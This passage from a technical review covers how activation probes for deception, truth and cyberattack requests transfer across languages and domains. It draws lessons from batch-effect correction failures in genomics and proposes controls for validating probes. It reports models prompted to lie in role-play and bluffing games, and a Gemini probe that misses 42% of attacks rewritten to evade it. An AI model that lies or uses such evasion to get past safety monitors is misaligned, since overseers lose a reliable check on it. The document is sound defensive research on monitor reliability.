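To test transfer across languages, Nyoma represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations of 48 fixed prompts and trained a probe on those similarities. The probe was trained on English answers about capital cities and had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Because it used similarities instead of the activations themselves, this is not direct evidence that an ordinary linear probe would transfer equally well.

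The prompts could explain both results more simply. Every lie in these tests came from the same role-playing template, which invites the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A probe that detected the game rather than the lying would also score 1.000 on every topic, and probably in every language the template was translated into. Nyoma acknowledges this problem for the test across topics.

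In the language test, the prompts for lies were also longer than the honest ones, averaging 72.9 tokens compared with 42.8. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to equalise the lengths, and the AUROC across languages stayed at 1.000. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the template could still explain the result.

The same padding caused problems when Nyoma moved probes from Qwen to another model family, Phi-3. AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the scores were almost completely reversed. Adding filler to honest prompts should not reverse the scores of a probe that detects only deception. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler but leaves the question unresolved.

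A better test of the template is to change it. Nyoma trained probes on lies from the role-playing game and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, where the model has to make the user believe something false. Nyoma also ran the test in the other direction. The average AUROC was 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families. The drop from 1.000 suggests that the template contributed to the perfect scores, although much of the ranking carried over. The instruction to deceive may explain part of this transfer, since both games contain one. Neither game tests how the probes would rank lies that a model tells without such an instruction.

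## When a correction erases the signal or invents one

Biologists had to combine measurements from different settings long before anyone trained a probe, and they have documented in detail how corrections go wrong. Most of the evidence comes from studies of gene expression, which measure how active each of thousands of genes is in a tissue sample. Two laboratories can get different readings from identical tissue because their chemicals or machines differ. This difference is called a batch effect. Each part of these studies has a counterpart in work on probes.

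| Gene expression | Probes |
|---|---|
| A tissue sample | A text |
| The activity of one gene | One coordinate of an activation, or the probe's score |
| Batch, such as a laboratory or a day | Language or domain |
| Study group, such as patients and controls | Safety label, such as deceptive and honest |
| Testing which genes differ between groups | Training and testing a probe |

ComBat, which dates from 2007, is one of the most widely used corrections. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*, write its model for gene g in sample j of batch i as

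Y = α_g + Xβ_g + γ_ig + δ_ig ε_ijg

Here α_g is the gene's baseline activity, Xβ_g is the effect of the study group, and ε is random noise. The batch shifts the gene's measured activity by γ_ig (location) and multiplies the noise by δ_ig (scale). ComBat estimates both, subtracts the shift and divides out the scaling. Because batches are often small, it also pulls each gene's estimates toward values typical of the other genes in the batch.

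Applied to activations, this would align the means and rescale each coordinate separately. Unlike CORAL, it would not match the correlations between coordinates. Jain and colleagues used a simple version of it when they standardised the sycophancy data.

ComBat users must decide whether to include the group term Xβ_g when estimating batch effects. Leaving it out can erase a real difference between groups, and including it can produce a false one.

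### Centring two languages with different shares of deception

Suppose a researcher pools 100 English texts, 10 of them deceptive, with 100 Swahili texts, 90 of them deceptive. In both languages a probe's scores average 2 for deceptive texts and −2 for honest ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If Swahili also shifted every score by δ, then 0.8δ would end up in the difference between the deceptive and honest averages, because Swahili supplies 90% of the deceptive texts and 10% of the honest ones. Centring each language on its own average removes δ, whatever its size, but it also has this effect:

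| Texts | Number | Average score without an offset | After centring each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, deceptive | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |
| English, honest | 90 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Swahili, deceptive | 90 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Swahili, honest | 10 | −2 | −3.6 |

Deceptive texts now average 0.72 overall and honest ones −0.72, so centring has reduced the gap from 4 to 1.44, or 36% of its original size. Subtracting the language averages removed the rest, because those averages differed only in reflecting each language's share of deceptive texts. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) gives the general result for gene expression: when groups are unevenly spread over batches, each batch average contains part of the group difference, and subtracting it shrinks that difference.

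Within each language the gap is still 4 and AUROC is still 0.998. Over the pooled texts, AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.77. (The prevalence error described earlier is the same effect when only the target is centred.)

When each language has the same number of texts, the share of the gap that survives centring is the average of π(1 − π) over the languages, divided by π(1 − π) for the pooled prevalence. Mild imbalance removes little of the gap. If 40% of the texts are deceptive in one language and 60% in the other, centring keeps 96% of the gap, and with 30% and 70% it keeps 84%. If every English text is honest and every Swahili text is deceptive, centring removes the whole gap. No other correction could recover it from that dataset, because a difference between languages and a difference between honesty and deception would produce the same activations.

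With three or more groups, centring can also create a difference. Suppose the probe's average score is 4 for lies and 0 for both honest mistakes and correct answers. The English data contain 50 lies and 50 honest mistakes, and the Swahili data contain 100 correct answers. Centring subtracts the mean of each language, which is 2 for English and 0 for Swahili. Honest mistakes then average −2 and correct answers 0, so the probe seems to distinguish two kinds of answer that it originally scored the same. Nygaard and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated gene with three groups in two batches.

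### Erasing language with a projection

Centring requires the language of every text. Linear concept erasure instead applies one map to all texts, after which no linear classifier can predict the language better than a constant guess. The best-known version, LEACE, dates from 2023. It looks for the projection P that changes the activations X as little as possible, on average, while leaving no covariance between PX and the attribute C:

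P = I − W⁺(WΣ_XC)(WΣ_XC)⁺W

W is the whitening matrix, Σ_XC is the covariance between activations and attribute, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. The map whitens the activations, removes the directions in which they vary with the attribute, and undoes the whitening. With two languages, zero covariance means that the two language averages are equal.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) applied LEACE to text embeddings, which are vectors meant to place similar documents close together. The paper tested ten embedding models on summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. With one mid-sized multilingual model, the nearest document to a German or French summary was its counterpart in the other language 18% of the time before erasure and 75% afterwards. Two erasers fitted to other document collections did not lower the scores of two models on general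 retrieval benchmarks.

The court summaries suit the method well because each language covers the same kinds of decisions. Fan and colleagues assume in their derivation that content and language are uncorrelated, and they warn that if the two are correlated, the projection can distort the content too.

In the 10/90 example, erasure can do more damage than centring. Suppose the first coordinate of each activation carries the deception signal, with a gap of 4, and the second carries noise. If Swahili has no offset, the language averages still differ by 3.2 along the first coordinate. LEACE removes that coordinate, and every linear probe drops to an AUROC of 0.5, even within one language. If Swahili is instead offset by 3.2 along the second coordinate, the language averages differ along a diagonal, and the best probe on the erased activations keeps a gap of 2.8 standard deviations and an AUROC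 of 0.98. With an offset of 10, it would keep a gap of 3.8, so erasure is most dangerous when the offset between languages is small.

### Corrections that preserve the group difference

One way to avoid erasure is to include labels for which texts are deceptive when fitting the correction. A two-way model estimates the effects of language and label together, using comparisons within each language, and then subtracts only the estimated language effect. On average, this keeps the full gap between the classes, but Nygaard and colleagues show that it also makes the results of the later analysis look more certain than they are.

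Consider one coordinate in the 10/90 example, with noise of standard deviation σ. Comparing n₁ deceptive texts with n₂ honest ones gives the difference a variance of σ²/ν, where

ν = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Each language has 10 texts in one class and 90 in the other, so it contributes ν = 9. Together, the two languages give ν = 18, so the true standard error of the class difference is σ/√18, or 0.24σ. But after the correction, the dataset looks like 100 deceptive and 100 honest texts with no division by language. Analysing it that way gives ν = 50 and a standard error of 0.14σ.

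An ordinary test at the 5% level declares a difference when it exceeds 1.96 reported standard errors. That is only 1.18 true standard errors, which chance alone exceeds 24% of the time. Collecting more texts does not help, because the ratio of the two standard errors depends only on the imbalance. The ratio of the two sample sizes, 18/50, is the same 36% as before. With centring, the imbalance shrinks the difference, whereas a correction that preserves the groups keeps the difference at its original size but leaves the lost precision unreported.

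The error arises because the estimated language effect is uncertain. If the estimate is wrong by 0.1, every Swahili text moves by 0.1 relative to every English one, and the class difference changes by 0.08. The correction therefore replaces the original batch effect with a smaller one caused by estimation error, and the later analysis does not account for it.

Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. It had 34 samples of one and 11 of the other, spread very unevenly over 17 chips. When they corrected the data using ComBat with the treatment included, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the drugs at a false discovery rate of 5%, a setting meant to keep false findings to about one in twenty. When they left the data uncorrected and included the chip in the final statistical model, only 11 genes did. The original researchers had processed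 the data differently, so the 2,011 genes are not their published result.

### The same error in a trained probe

Researchers who train probes rarely test coordinates one by one, but the error can still produce a false signal. Suppose activations have 200 uncorrelated coordinates that are unrelated to both deception and language, and the texts are split 10/90 as before. The researcher fits the two-way correction to all 200 texts, trains a difference-of-means probe on half of them and tests it on the other half. The expected AUROC is about 0.90 instead of 0.5, because the test labels helped determine the correction.

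Fitting the correction on the training half alone solves only part of the problem. AUROC within each language returns to 0.5, but AUROC over the pooled test texts stays at about 0.90. The estimated language effect is slightly wrong in every coordinate, so subtracting it shifts the two languages relative to each other, and this shift aligns with the probe's weights. The probe has learned to recognise the language from a difference that the correction introduced. Because the language predicts the label nine times out of ten, the probe appears to detect deception.

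### ComBat on random numbers

Zindler, Frieling and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating ComBat*, measured the problem on data in which every finding is false. They took the average and spread of about 758,000 sites on human DNA from 69 patients and generated random values with the same averages and spreads. They divided 48 simulated samples into cases and controls, assigned them to rows and chips as in a real experiment, and ran ComBat through a common software package that automatically includes the study group. Over 100 runs, these were the average numbers of sites that appeared to differ between cases and controls at a false discovery rate of 5%:

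| Arrangement of cases and controls | False findings |
|---|---|
| Balanced across chips | 3,160 |
| Random | 5,597 |
| Unbalanced | 109,097 |

The false findings in the balanced arrangement are surprising because Nygaard and colleagues' formula predicts no inflation from imbalance there. A likely reason is that 14 rows and chips are a lot to estimate from 48 samples, and the later test treats all 48 as independent. With more samples, the balanced arrangement produced almost no false findings. In the unbalanced one, they rose to about 518,000 with 768 samples, although the number of chips also rose from 6 to 96.

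When Zindler and colleagues ran ComBat without the study group as a covariate, false findings nearly vanished, but in the unbalanced arrangement ComBat missed many real differences they had added. Without any correction, data with simulated batch effects and an unbalanced arrangement gave about 42,000 false findings on average.

They also simulated the designs of two published cautionary reports. For the first, they predicted about 103,000 false sites, where the report had found 94,191. For the second, they predicted about 11,300 and 23,500 in two comparisons, where the report had found 9,612 and 19,214. The close agreement suggests that researchers can use random data to predict how a correction will behave on a real design. Zindler and colleagues recommend running any analysis on random data first. For a probe, a researcher could replace the activations with noise while keeping the real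 languages and labels. Scrambling the pairs, as in the test of RoSh, is a related control for rotations.

### Accounting for the correction's uncertainty

The best protection is a balanced design, with every group spread evenly over the batches. For existing data, Nygaard and colleagues recommend a one-step analysis that leaves the data uncorrected and includes the batch in the model that compares the groups. Estimating the group and batch effects together gives the right uncertainty.

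Subtracting an estimated batch effect makes the corrected samples correlated, because each now depends on the others in its batch. For analyses that need corrected data, Li and colleagues, who include one of ComBat's creators, propose ComBat+Cor, which calculates these correlations from the design and passes them to a regression that allows for correlated data. The correlation matrix has no inverse, so they add a little noise to it, typically 1%.

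They tested the methods on simulations of a bladder cancer study with 57 samples in five batches, three of which contained only cancer samples or only controls. The table gives the share of unaffected genes that each method wrongly declared different at the 5% level and, in brackets, the share of truly different genes it found.

| Method | Batches differ slightly in spread | Batches differ greatly in spread |
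|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.3% (97.3%) | 22.6% (93.1%) |
| ComBat, then an ordinary test | 18.3% (99.6%) | 3.4% (98.2%) |
| One-step analysis | 5.1% (98.5%) | 8.1% (90.0%) |
| ComBat+Cor | 4.8% (98.6%) | 0.6% (94.0%) |

Both remedies worked when the batches differed mostly by a shift. When the batches also differed greatly in spread, the one-step analysis gave too many false positives, probably because its model assumes equal noise in all batches, and ComBat+Cor became too conservative. Even the flawed use of ComBat was better than no correction, but with 18,000 unaffected genes and 2,000 affected ones, 39% of the genes it selected at a supposed false discovery rate of 5% were false positives.

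### Cancer classifiers built on zeros

In a study of microbes in tumours, a correction created a false signal. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that traces of microbial DNA could identify the type of cancer a patient had. They searched 17,625 samples from a large public cancer archive for microbial sequences, corrected the counts for differences between sequencing centres with a method called Voom-SNM, and trained classifiers. Most of the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate.

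Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found two faults. The first was that Poore and colleagues had counted millions of human sequences as microbial, partly because the reference database contained bacterial genomes contaminated with human DNA. In bladder cancer samples, they had counted an average of 560,000 sequences from the bacterium *Streptococcus*, while the reanalysis found 36.

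The other fault was in the correction. The most important feature for recognising one adrenal cancer was a virus that infects shrimp. Only one sample contained any sequence from this virus, and it was not one of the 79 tumours of this type. Yet after the correction, 71 of the 79 had the same value for the virus, 3.078874655, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low, so a classifier could recognise the cancer from this number alone.

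Gihawi and colleagues tested how far this went by selecting samples and microbes for which every original count was zero, so that no classifier could learn anything from the original counts. They replaced each zero with its corrected value, producing a table of 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes, and reran the original classification code for 32 cancer types. The median classifier detected 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 classifiers did at least as well as the published versions.

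Gihawi and colleagues could not say exactly which step went wrong, but suspected that the correction had leaked information about the cancers into the data. The original researchers replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024) that they had never given the correction the cancer type. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information could have leaked in anyway. The cancer types were unevenly spread across the sequencing centres: ten came only from one centre, and another centre had handled just four. Voom-SNM turns zeros into other numbers and then adjusts them by centre, so the adjusted values can reveal the centre, and through it the cancer. This resembles the probe that learned to recognise Swahili.

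Sepich-Poore and colleagues' main defence was to repeat the classification separately within each of seven centres. The corrected data gave the same AUROCs as the uncorrected data, and the classifiers relied on similar microbes. The team also got similar results with ConQuR, a newer correction designed for microbial data. When they scrambled the labels, the classifiers failed, as expected.

These tests have little power to detect the suspected artefact. Within one centre, an adjustment for the centre is much the same for every sample, so it should barely affect the ranking, just as mean alignment leaves AUROC unchanged within one language. Scrambling the labels breaks the link between centre and cancer type, so even a classifier that relied on the centre would perform poorly on them. The all-zero test keeps that link, so it is more informative. The within-centre results suggest that the uncorrected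 counts differed between cancers, but those counts were also in dispute. Sepich-Poore and colleagues also reprocessed the archive with several methods, including their critics' method, and report that cancer types still differed.

*Nature* had experts review both the criticism and the response. In June 2024 it retracted the paper with the agreement of all its authors. The notice in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) says that some of the paper's conclusions were "no longer supported". Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Rob Knight, who led the research, said the retraction was warranted but the main conclusions were true. More than a dozen other studies had used the data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them in *Retraction Note* after failing to reproduce its results with updated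 methods. The journal iMeta issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about another, on adrenal cancer.

The correction also affected a later study of fungi in tumours. Coster, Margalit and colleagues (2026), in *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, found that its microbial counts were much closer to Gihawi and colleagues' figures, but that Voom-SNM had again created false signals. One fungus was the third most important feature for distinguishing prostate tumours from normal tissue, although 665 of the 666 samples contained no trace of it. Coster and colleagues report that a threshold on its corrected value selects 351 samples, of which 332, or 94.6%, are tumours. About 90% of all the samples were tumours, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. But the threshold still flags 55% of the tumours and only 29% of the normal samples, and raw counts that are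 almost all zero should not separate the two groups at all.

Coster and colleagues replaced Voom-SNM with 14 combinations of normalisation and correction methods, none of which used the biological labels, and accepted only associations that appeared with all 14. This excludes associations that only one combination produces, but it can't detect an error that all 14 share.

As of October 2026, Zhu and colleagues consider the retracted study's findings unreliable but think the general approach is usable with better databases and controls. For example, sequencing finds the papillomavirus that causes cervical cancer in cervical tumours. Researchers don't yet know whether most cancers have a distinctive set of microbes, and many tumours may contain too little microbial material to tell from contamination.

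### Correcting batches that do not differ

A correction should change the data very little when there is no batch difference to remove. In *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, Antonsson and Melsted (2025) tested eight methods for data that record gene activity in individual cells. They randomly split the cells in real datasets into two invented batches and applied each method, repeating the split 25 times. Because the split was random, any substantial change had to come from the correction.

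In one set of blood cells, 179 genes differed between two cell types before correction, and more than 800 did after correction with MNN or Seurat. LIGER and SCVI changed the grouping of cells the most. ComBat hardly changed the grouping, but in gut cells it raised the number of genes that appeared to differ from about 200 to about 1,900 when the later test also included the batch.

Antonsson and Melsted recommend only Harmony, which changed little in any of their tests. Part of its advantage is that it adjusts a compressed version of the data used for grouping cells and leaves the gene measurements alone, so it can affect gene comparisons only through the groups. A random split also cannot show how well a method removes a real batch effect, since a method that did nothing would get a perfect score.

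The same test works for probes. A researcher can randomly split English texts into two invented languages, fit the correction from one to the other, and measure how much the scores, the threshold and AUROC change. A correction such as CORAL, which estimates millions of covariances, may fail this test at a sample size where mean alignment passes.

### When to refuse a correction

In *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration*, McCarter (2026) argues that researchers should not combine batches when the batch effect differs between cell types. If the effect is the same for all cells, one map can undo it. If it differs, a researcher could fit a separate map for each cell type, but McCarter rejects this on the grounds that no correction can make such batches comparable.

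His own method, ConDo, uses cell types only to find one shared linear map. It looks for the map that makes cells of each type match cells of the same type in the other batch, giving more weight to types that are common in both. It then applies that map to every cell, including those whose type is unknown. Differences in cell-type proportions between the batches therefore don't distort the result the way they distort centring.

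ConDo ranked first among methods that return corrected gene measurements on five of six large datasets, but this counts the better of its two versions on each dataset. The benchmark also makes cell-type labels available to the methods and uses the same labels for scoring. ComBat and most of the other methods used only the batch, so some of ConDo's advantage may come from having seen the cell-type labels.

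McCarter's argument suggests testing a probe by estimating the shift between two languages separately from honest and deceptive texts. A single shift can align both classes if the two estimates agree, but not if they differ by more than chance would explain, as they appeared to in Kim and colleagues' Parkinson's recordings. This test is weak under the 10/90 design. Each shift has a standard error of 0.33σ along the probe and their difference has one of 0.47σ, so the shifts would have to differ by about 0.9σ before the test could reliably distinguish them.

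### Rules for correcting activations

Test labels should not be used to estimate a correction's averages, covariances or rotations, or to choose between corrections or layers. A researcher who tries twenty corrections and reports the one with the best test AUROC has used the test labels, even if each correction was fitted without them.

Centring each class separately is never a sound correction, because it can create a signal where the probe found none. Suppose a probe gives deceptive and honest Swahili texts the same distribution of scores. Moving the deceptive texts to the average of the English deceptive texts, and the honest ones to the average of the English honest texts, would create a gap of 4 between the average scores and an AUROC of 0.998. The method is also useless in practice because it requires the label of each new text before the probe can score it. It is safe to use labels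 from a separate sample to estimate one shift for both classes.

An estimate of uncertainty should include the error in the correction itself. The bootstrap can do this by drawing new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and repeating the whole analysis on each. Each repeat must refit the correction, or the estimate will leave out the correction's error. That error can matter even for a simple threshold. A shift estimated from 90 honest English texts and 10 honest Swahili ones has a standard error of 0.33σ. In the example, with a threshold at zero, an error of that size changes the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to either 1.0% or 4.8%, depending on its direction.

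When training one probe on several languages, it is better to balance the labels within each language. If that isn't possible, the alternative is to give each language its own intercept in the regression and leave the activations uncorrected, which is the counterpart of the one-step analysis. Either way, it is important to report AUROC within each language, because a probe that has only learned to recognise the language will score 0.5 there.

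### Where a fixed probe is safer

Most of the biologists' failures come from looking for differences in the same data they have just corrected, often with thousands of genes to choose from. A researcher who trains a probe on English, fixes its weights and then moves it to Swahili faces less risk. Mean alignment doesn't change how the probe ranks Swahili texts against each other, and a few labelled texts are enough to detect a misplaced threshold. CORAL and rotations can ruin the ranking, but if the researcher fits them without Swahili labels and tests them on new Swahili texts, they won't systematically produce a high AUROC where there is no signal.

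Probe researchers can also compare a text with its translation, which is like comparing measurements of one tissue sample from two laboratories. Biologists rarely have this advantage.

Researchers lose this protection when they retrain the probe on corrected data from several languages, or report one AUROC for all the languages together. The protection is also weaker between domains, where there are no translations and a dataset often consists almost entirely of one class. If all the deceptive texts come from insider-trading scenarios and all the honest ones from trivia questions, class and domain are completely confounded, and a probe that scores perfectly on new texts from the same two sources may have learned only to recognise finance.

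## Checking a transferred probe before relying on it

A transferred probe needs testing on labelled target text that was not used to fit it, along with some tests that should fail, to catch a probe that has learned the wrong thing or a correction that has added an error.

### An acceptance procedure

1. Decide what the probe must detect, what counts as one alarm (a reply, a conversation or an agent's whole task), how many false alarms reviewers can handle, and what share of true cases the probe must catch.
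2. Divide the labelled target data into one part for choosing the correction and the threshold and another for testing. Keep all versions of a request, including translations and paraphrases, in the same part.
3. Freeze everything that affects a decision: the model version, layer, token position, weights, correction and threshold.
4. Score the test part once, and keep the awkward examples.
5. Score the same examples with the uncorrected probe and with a target-trained probe.
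6. Run the controls described below.

Step 2 matters because published datasets can overlap. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, audited activation probes on four tasks. In the public data for the refusal-prediction task, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. Gao compared AUROC with and without those requests and found no visible harm from the overlap in this case (0.934 with them, 0.942 without).

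The rules above forbid choosing the correction on the test data, which is a subtler leak. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of probe on 113 classification tasks. The researchers picked the best probe for each task on validation data and reported only that probe's test result. They dropped this rule when the test texts came from a different distribution, such as another language, because the validation data no longer resembled the test texts. Source-language validation data has the same weakness for a transferred probe, so the data used to choose a correction should come from the target.

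The comparison in step 5 also catches programming errors. Within one language, mean alignment must leave a fixed linear probe's AUROC unchanged, so any difference means there is a bug. CORAL or a rotation should raise the AUROC, and the target-trained probe shows roughly how much further it could rise. Detection rates are comparable only at equal false-alarm rates, because otherwise a correction that merely flags more texts will look like an improvement.

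### Controls and the errors they expose

Some controls remove the signal the probe is meant to detect, so a good score on them suggests that the probe is relying on something else. Other controls keep the signal but remove something that usually accompanies it, and the probe should still work on these.

| Control | What a sound probe does | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled training labels | Scores near 0.5 AUROC | Test labels that leaked into the fit, or a probe that reads the language |
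| A random direction | Scores near 0.5 AUROC, or gains nothing from a random shift | Classes that differ in too many ways, or a chance gain |
| A target sample with no positives | Stays within the false-alarm budget | A difference in prevalence treated as an offset |
| Matched hard negatives | Keeps most of its AUROC | A probe that reads topic or wording |
| Text written natively | Does about as well as on translations | Signals or labels that hold only for translated text |

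Shuffling the labels should come before the rest of the analysis, including the choice of layer and correction, and it works best within each language. In the earlier dataset, where 10% of English texts and 90% of Swahili texts are deceptive, a probe that recognises Swahili still reaches 0.90 over the pooled texts after this shuffling. Shuffling all the labels together would hide the problem by breaking the link between language and label. The all-zero data test of the cancer classifiers avoided this weakness.

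Replacing either the probe's weights or the fitted shift with a random direction gives a baseline for comparison. Random weights will separate the classes fairly well if harmful and harmless texts also differ in length, topic and format, because the two groups then lie apart along many directions. Testing several hundred sets of random weights shows how easy the test set is. A random shift of the same length as the fitted one should have almost no effect, as in the RoSh experiment. If it improves accuracy as much as the fitted shift does, the test set is probably too small to judge either.

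A person has to confirm that the sample of ordinary target traffic contains no positives. Refitting the correction on this sample makes the check on the probe stricter, because mean alignment would then flag half the negatives in the earlier worked example.

In Balani and Panda's study, *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, hard negatives sharply lowered AUROC in low-resource languages. The study also includes a check that needs no activations, a classifier that only counts tokens. Its AUROC was 0.69 on the easy set and 0.53 on the hard set, so length partly predicted the labels in the easy set.

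A good translation can still change what a prompt means to its reader. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translation scores but extreme differences in safety between languages. They found cultural or conceptual gaps in 12, such as American slurs or references to the FBI. In five of those, the native speaker also felt the framing had changed, for instance by becoming less threatening. Oppong and colleagues likewise call for multilingual safety tests that go beyond translated benchmarks.

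It also helps to test the probe on a contrast that contains no deception. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) studies language models playing Werewolf, a game of secret roles, in Chinese. Classifiers that counted words could separate the roles, but they did as well or better at telling villagers from special roles on the villagers' side. The researchers therefore treated the result as evidence about how each role talks and did not claim to have built a deception detector.

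### Baselines that read only the wording

Word-counting classifiers make a useful rival for any probe. In October 2026, Garg built them for several published probes, using no language model at all. The method for truth probes is:

1. Take the labelled statements on which the published probe was trained.
2. Represent each statement by its words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters, with less weight on those that occur in many statements.
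3. Train several linear and nonlinear classifiers on these features and choose one on held-out training data.
4. Test it once on new statements or, to study transfer, on the other dataset without any changes.

Garg calls the result a floor, because a probe that scores no higher gives no evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording. The table shows this floor alongside the accuracies given earlier for Marks and Tegmark's probes. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

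| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, Llama 2 13B | Probe, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top two rows, wording doesn't help identify true statements, yet the probes are nearly perfect. This is strong evidence that they detect something more general than wording. Testing on the training topic would have been much less informative, because wording alone reached 0.99 and 0.97 within the two number datasets, so a probe could score very well there without detecting truth. In the bottom row, the wording cues reverse between the two sets, so the wording classifier got every statement wrong. The 13B probe did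 almost as badly, scoring 0.07.

Published probes that read a user's age, gender, education or economic status from a conversation had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but classifiers using only the wording reached 0.92 to 0.98. Language models wrote those conversations to reveal the attributes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the chat model also represents them. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a word-frequency classifier did significantly worse than its probe on new datasets.

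A better text classifier could raise any of these baseline scores. For transfer across languages, it is fairer to train the baseline on a translation of the training set into the target language. A classifier trained on English words will score near chance on Amharic whatever the probe detects, so comparing against it would make every probe look better than it should.

### Lie detectors tested on role-play

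A baseline that reads only the answer would miss misleading cues in the prompt or in the model's own habits. To look for such cues, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes on falsehoods that a model tells while playing a character.

Researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a party member from Orwell's *1984* and an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. Each character answered about 100 yes/no questions. The dataset pairs each false answer from a character with a true one from the default assistant. It contains 8,916 responses, which one of the researchers reviewed by hand.

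In one version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognising the character's prompt. In the other, both answers follow the character's prompt. Three further datasets set truth against a cue that normally accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt gives the character a private false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it.
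- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

The table gives AUROC on Llama for ranking true answers above false ones. It has nine rows for the eight earlier probes because the researchers also adapted one of them to chat format.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
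|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
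| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes and no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes and no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers had the same prompt, so the prompt accounted for much of its earlier success. Compliance was the most widespread false cue. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answer that followed the formatting rule above the right answer that broke it, and the exception often gave reversed scores on the other tests.

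The labels are debatable. The researchers call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, but a model that plays a flat-earther on request may not be trying to deceive anyone. A probe that fails to separate the false answer from the true one might therefore be reasonably distinguishing role-play from deception. An AUROC of 0.33 is harder to explain this way, because the probe then tends to rate the false answer as more honest than the true one.

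The new probe's training data include questions where the prompt calls for the wrong answer, so truth no longer correlates with obedience or likelihood. Its perfect scores on the last three tests follow almost directly from that design. The role-play results are better evidence, and the probe scored at least 0.90 on them across all three models. Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three cue tests but only 0.17 when both answers had the same prompt.

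### Long contexts and many turns in Gemini

Production traffic can also differ from test data in length and structure. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations, then tested them on new distributions, including prompts of up to about a million tokens.

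| Probe | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | Attacks missed, multi-turn | False alarms, long ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 maxima over tokens | 10% | 0% | 21% | 82% |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |

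Averaging fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. A 100-token attack inside 900,000 tokens of code gets about one nine-thousandth of the weight. Taking the maximum leads to false alarms, since every extra harmless token is another chance for a high score. The researchers chose the probe in the last row, which computes weighted averages over short windows and keeps the highest. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

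They set thresholds on validation data from different distributions than the test data, a mismatch that a deployed probe will also face. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a false alarm on harmless security questions less than either. They also passed uncertain cases to a language model. Sending it about 8% of the prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

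This work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, but the chosen probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to escape detection. A constant shift would not have fixed the averaging probe, because the displacement depends on how much harmless text surrounds the attack.

### How a high AUROC can hide missed cases

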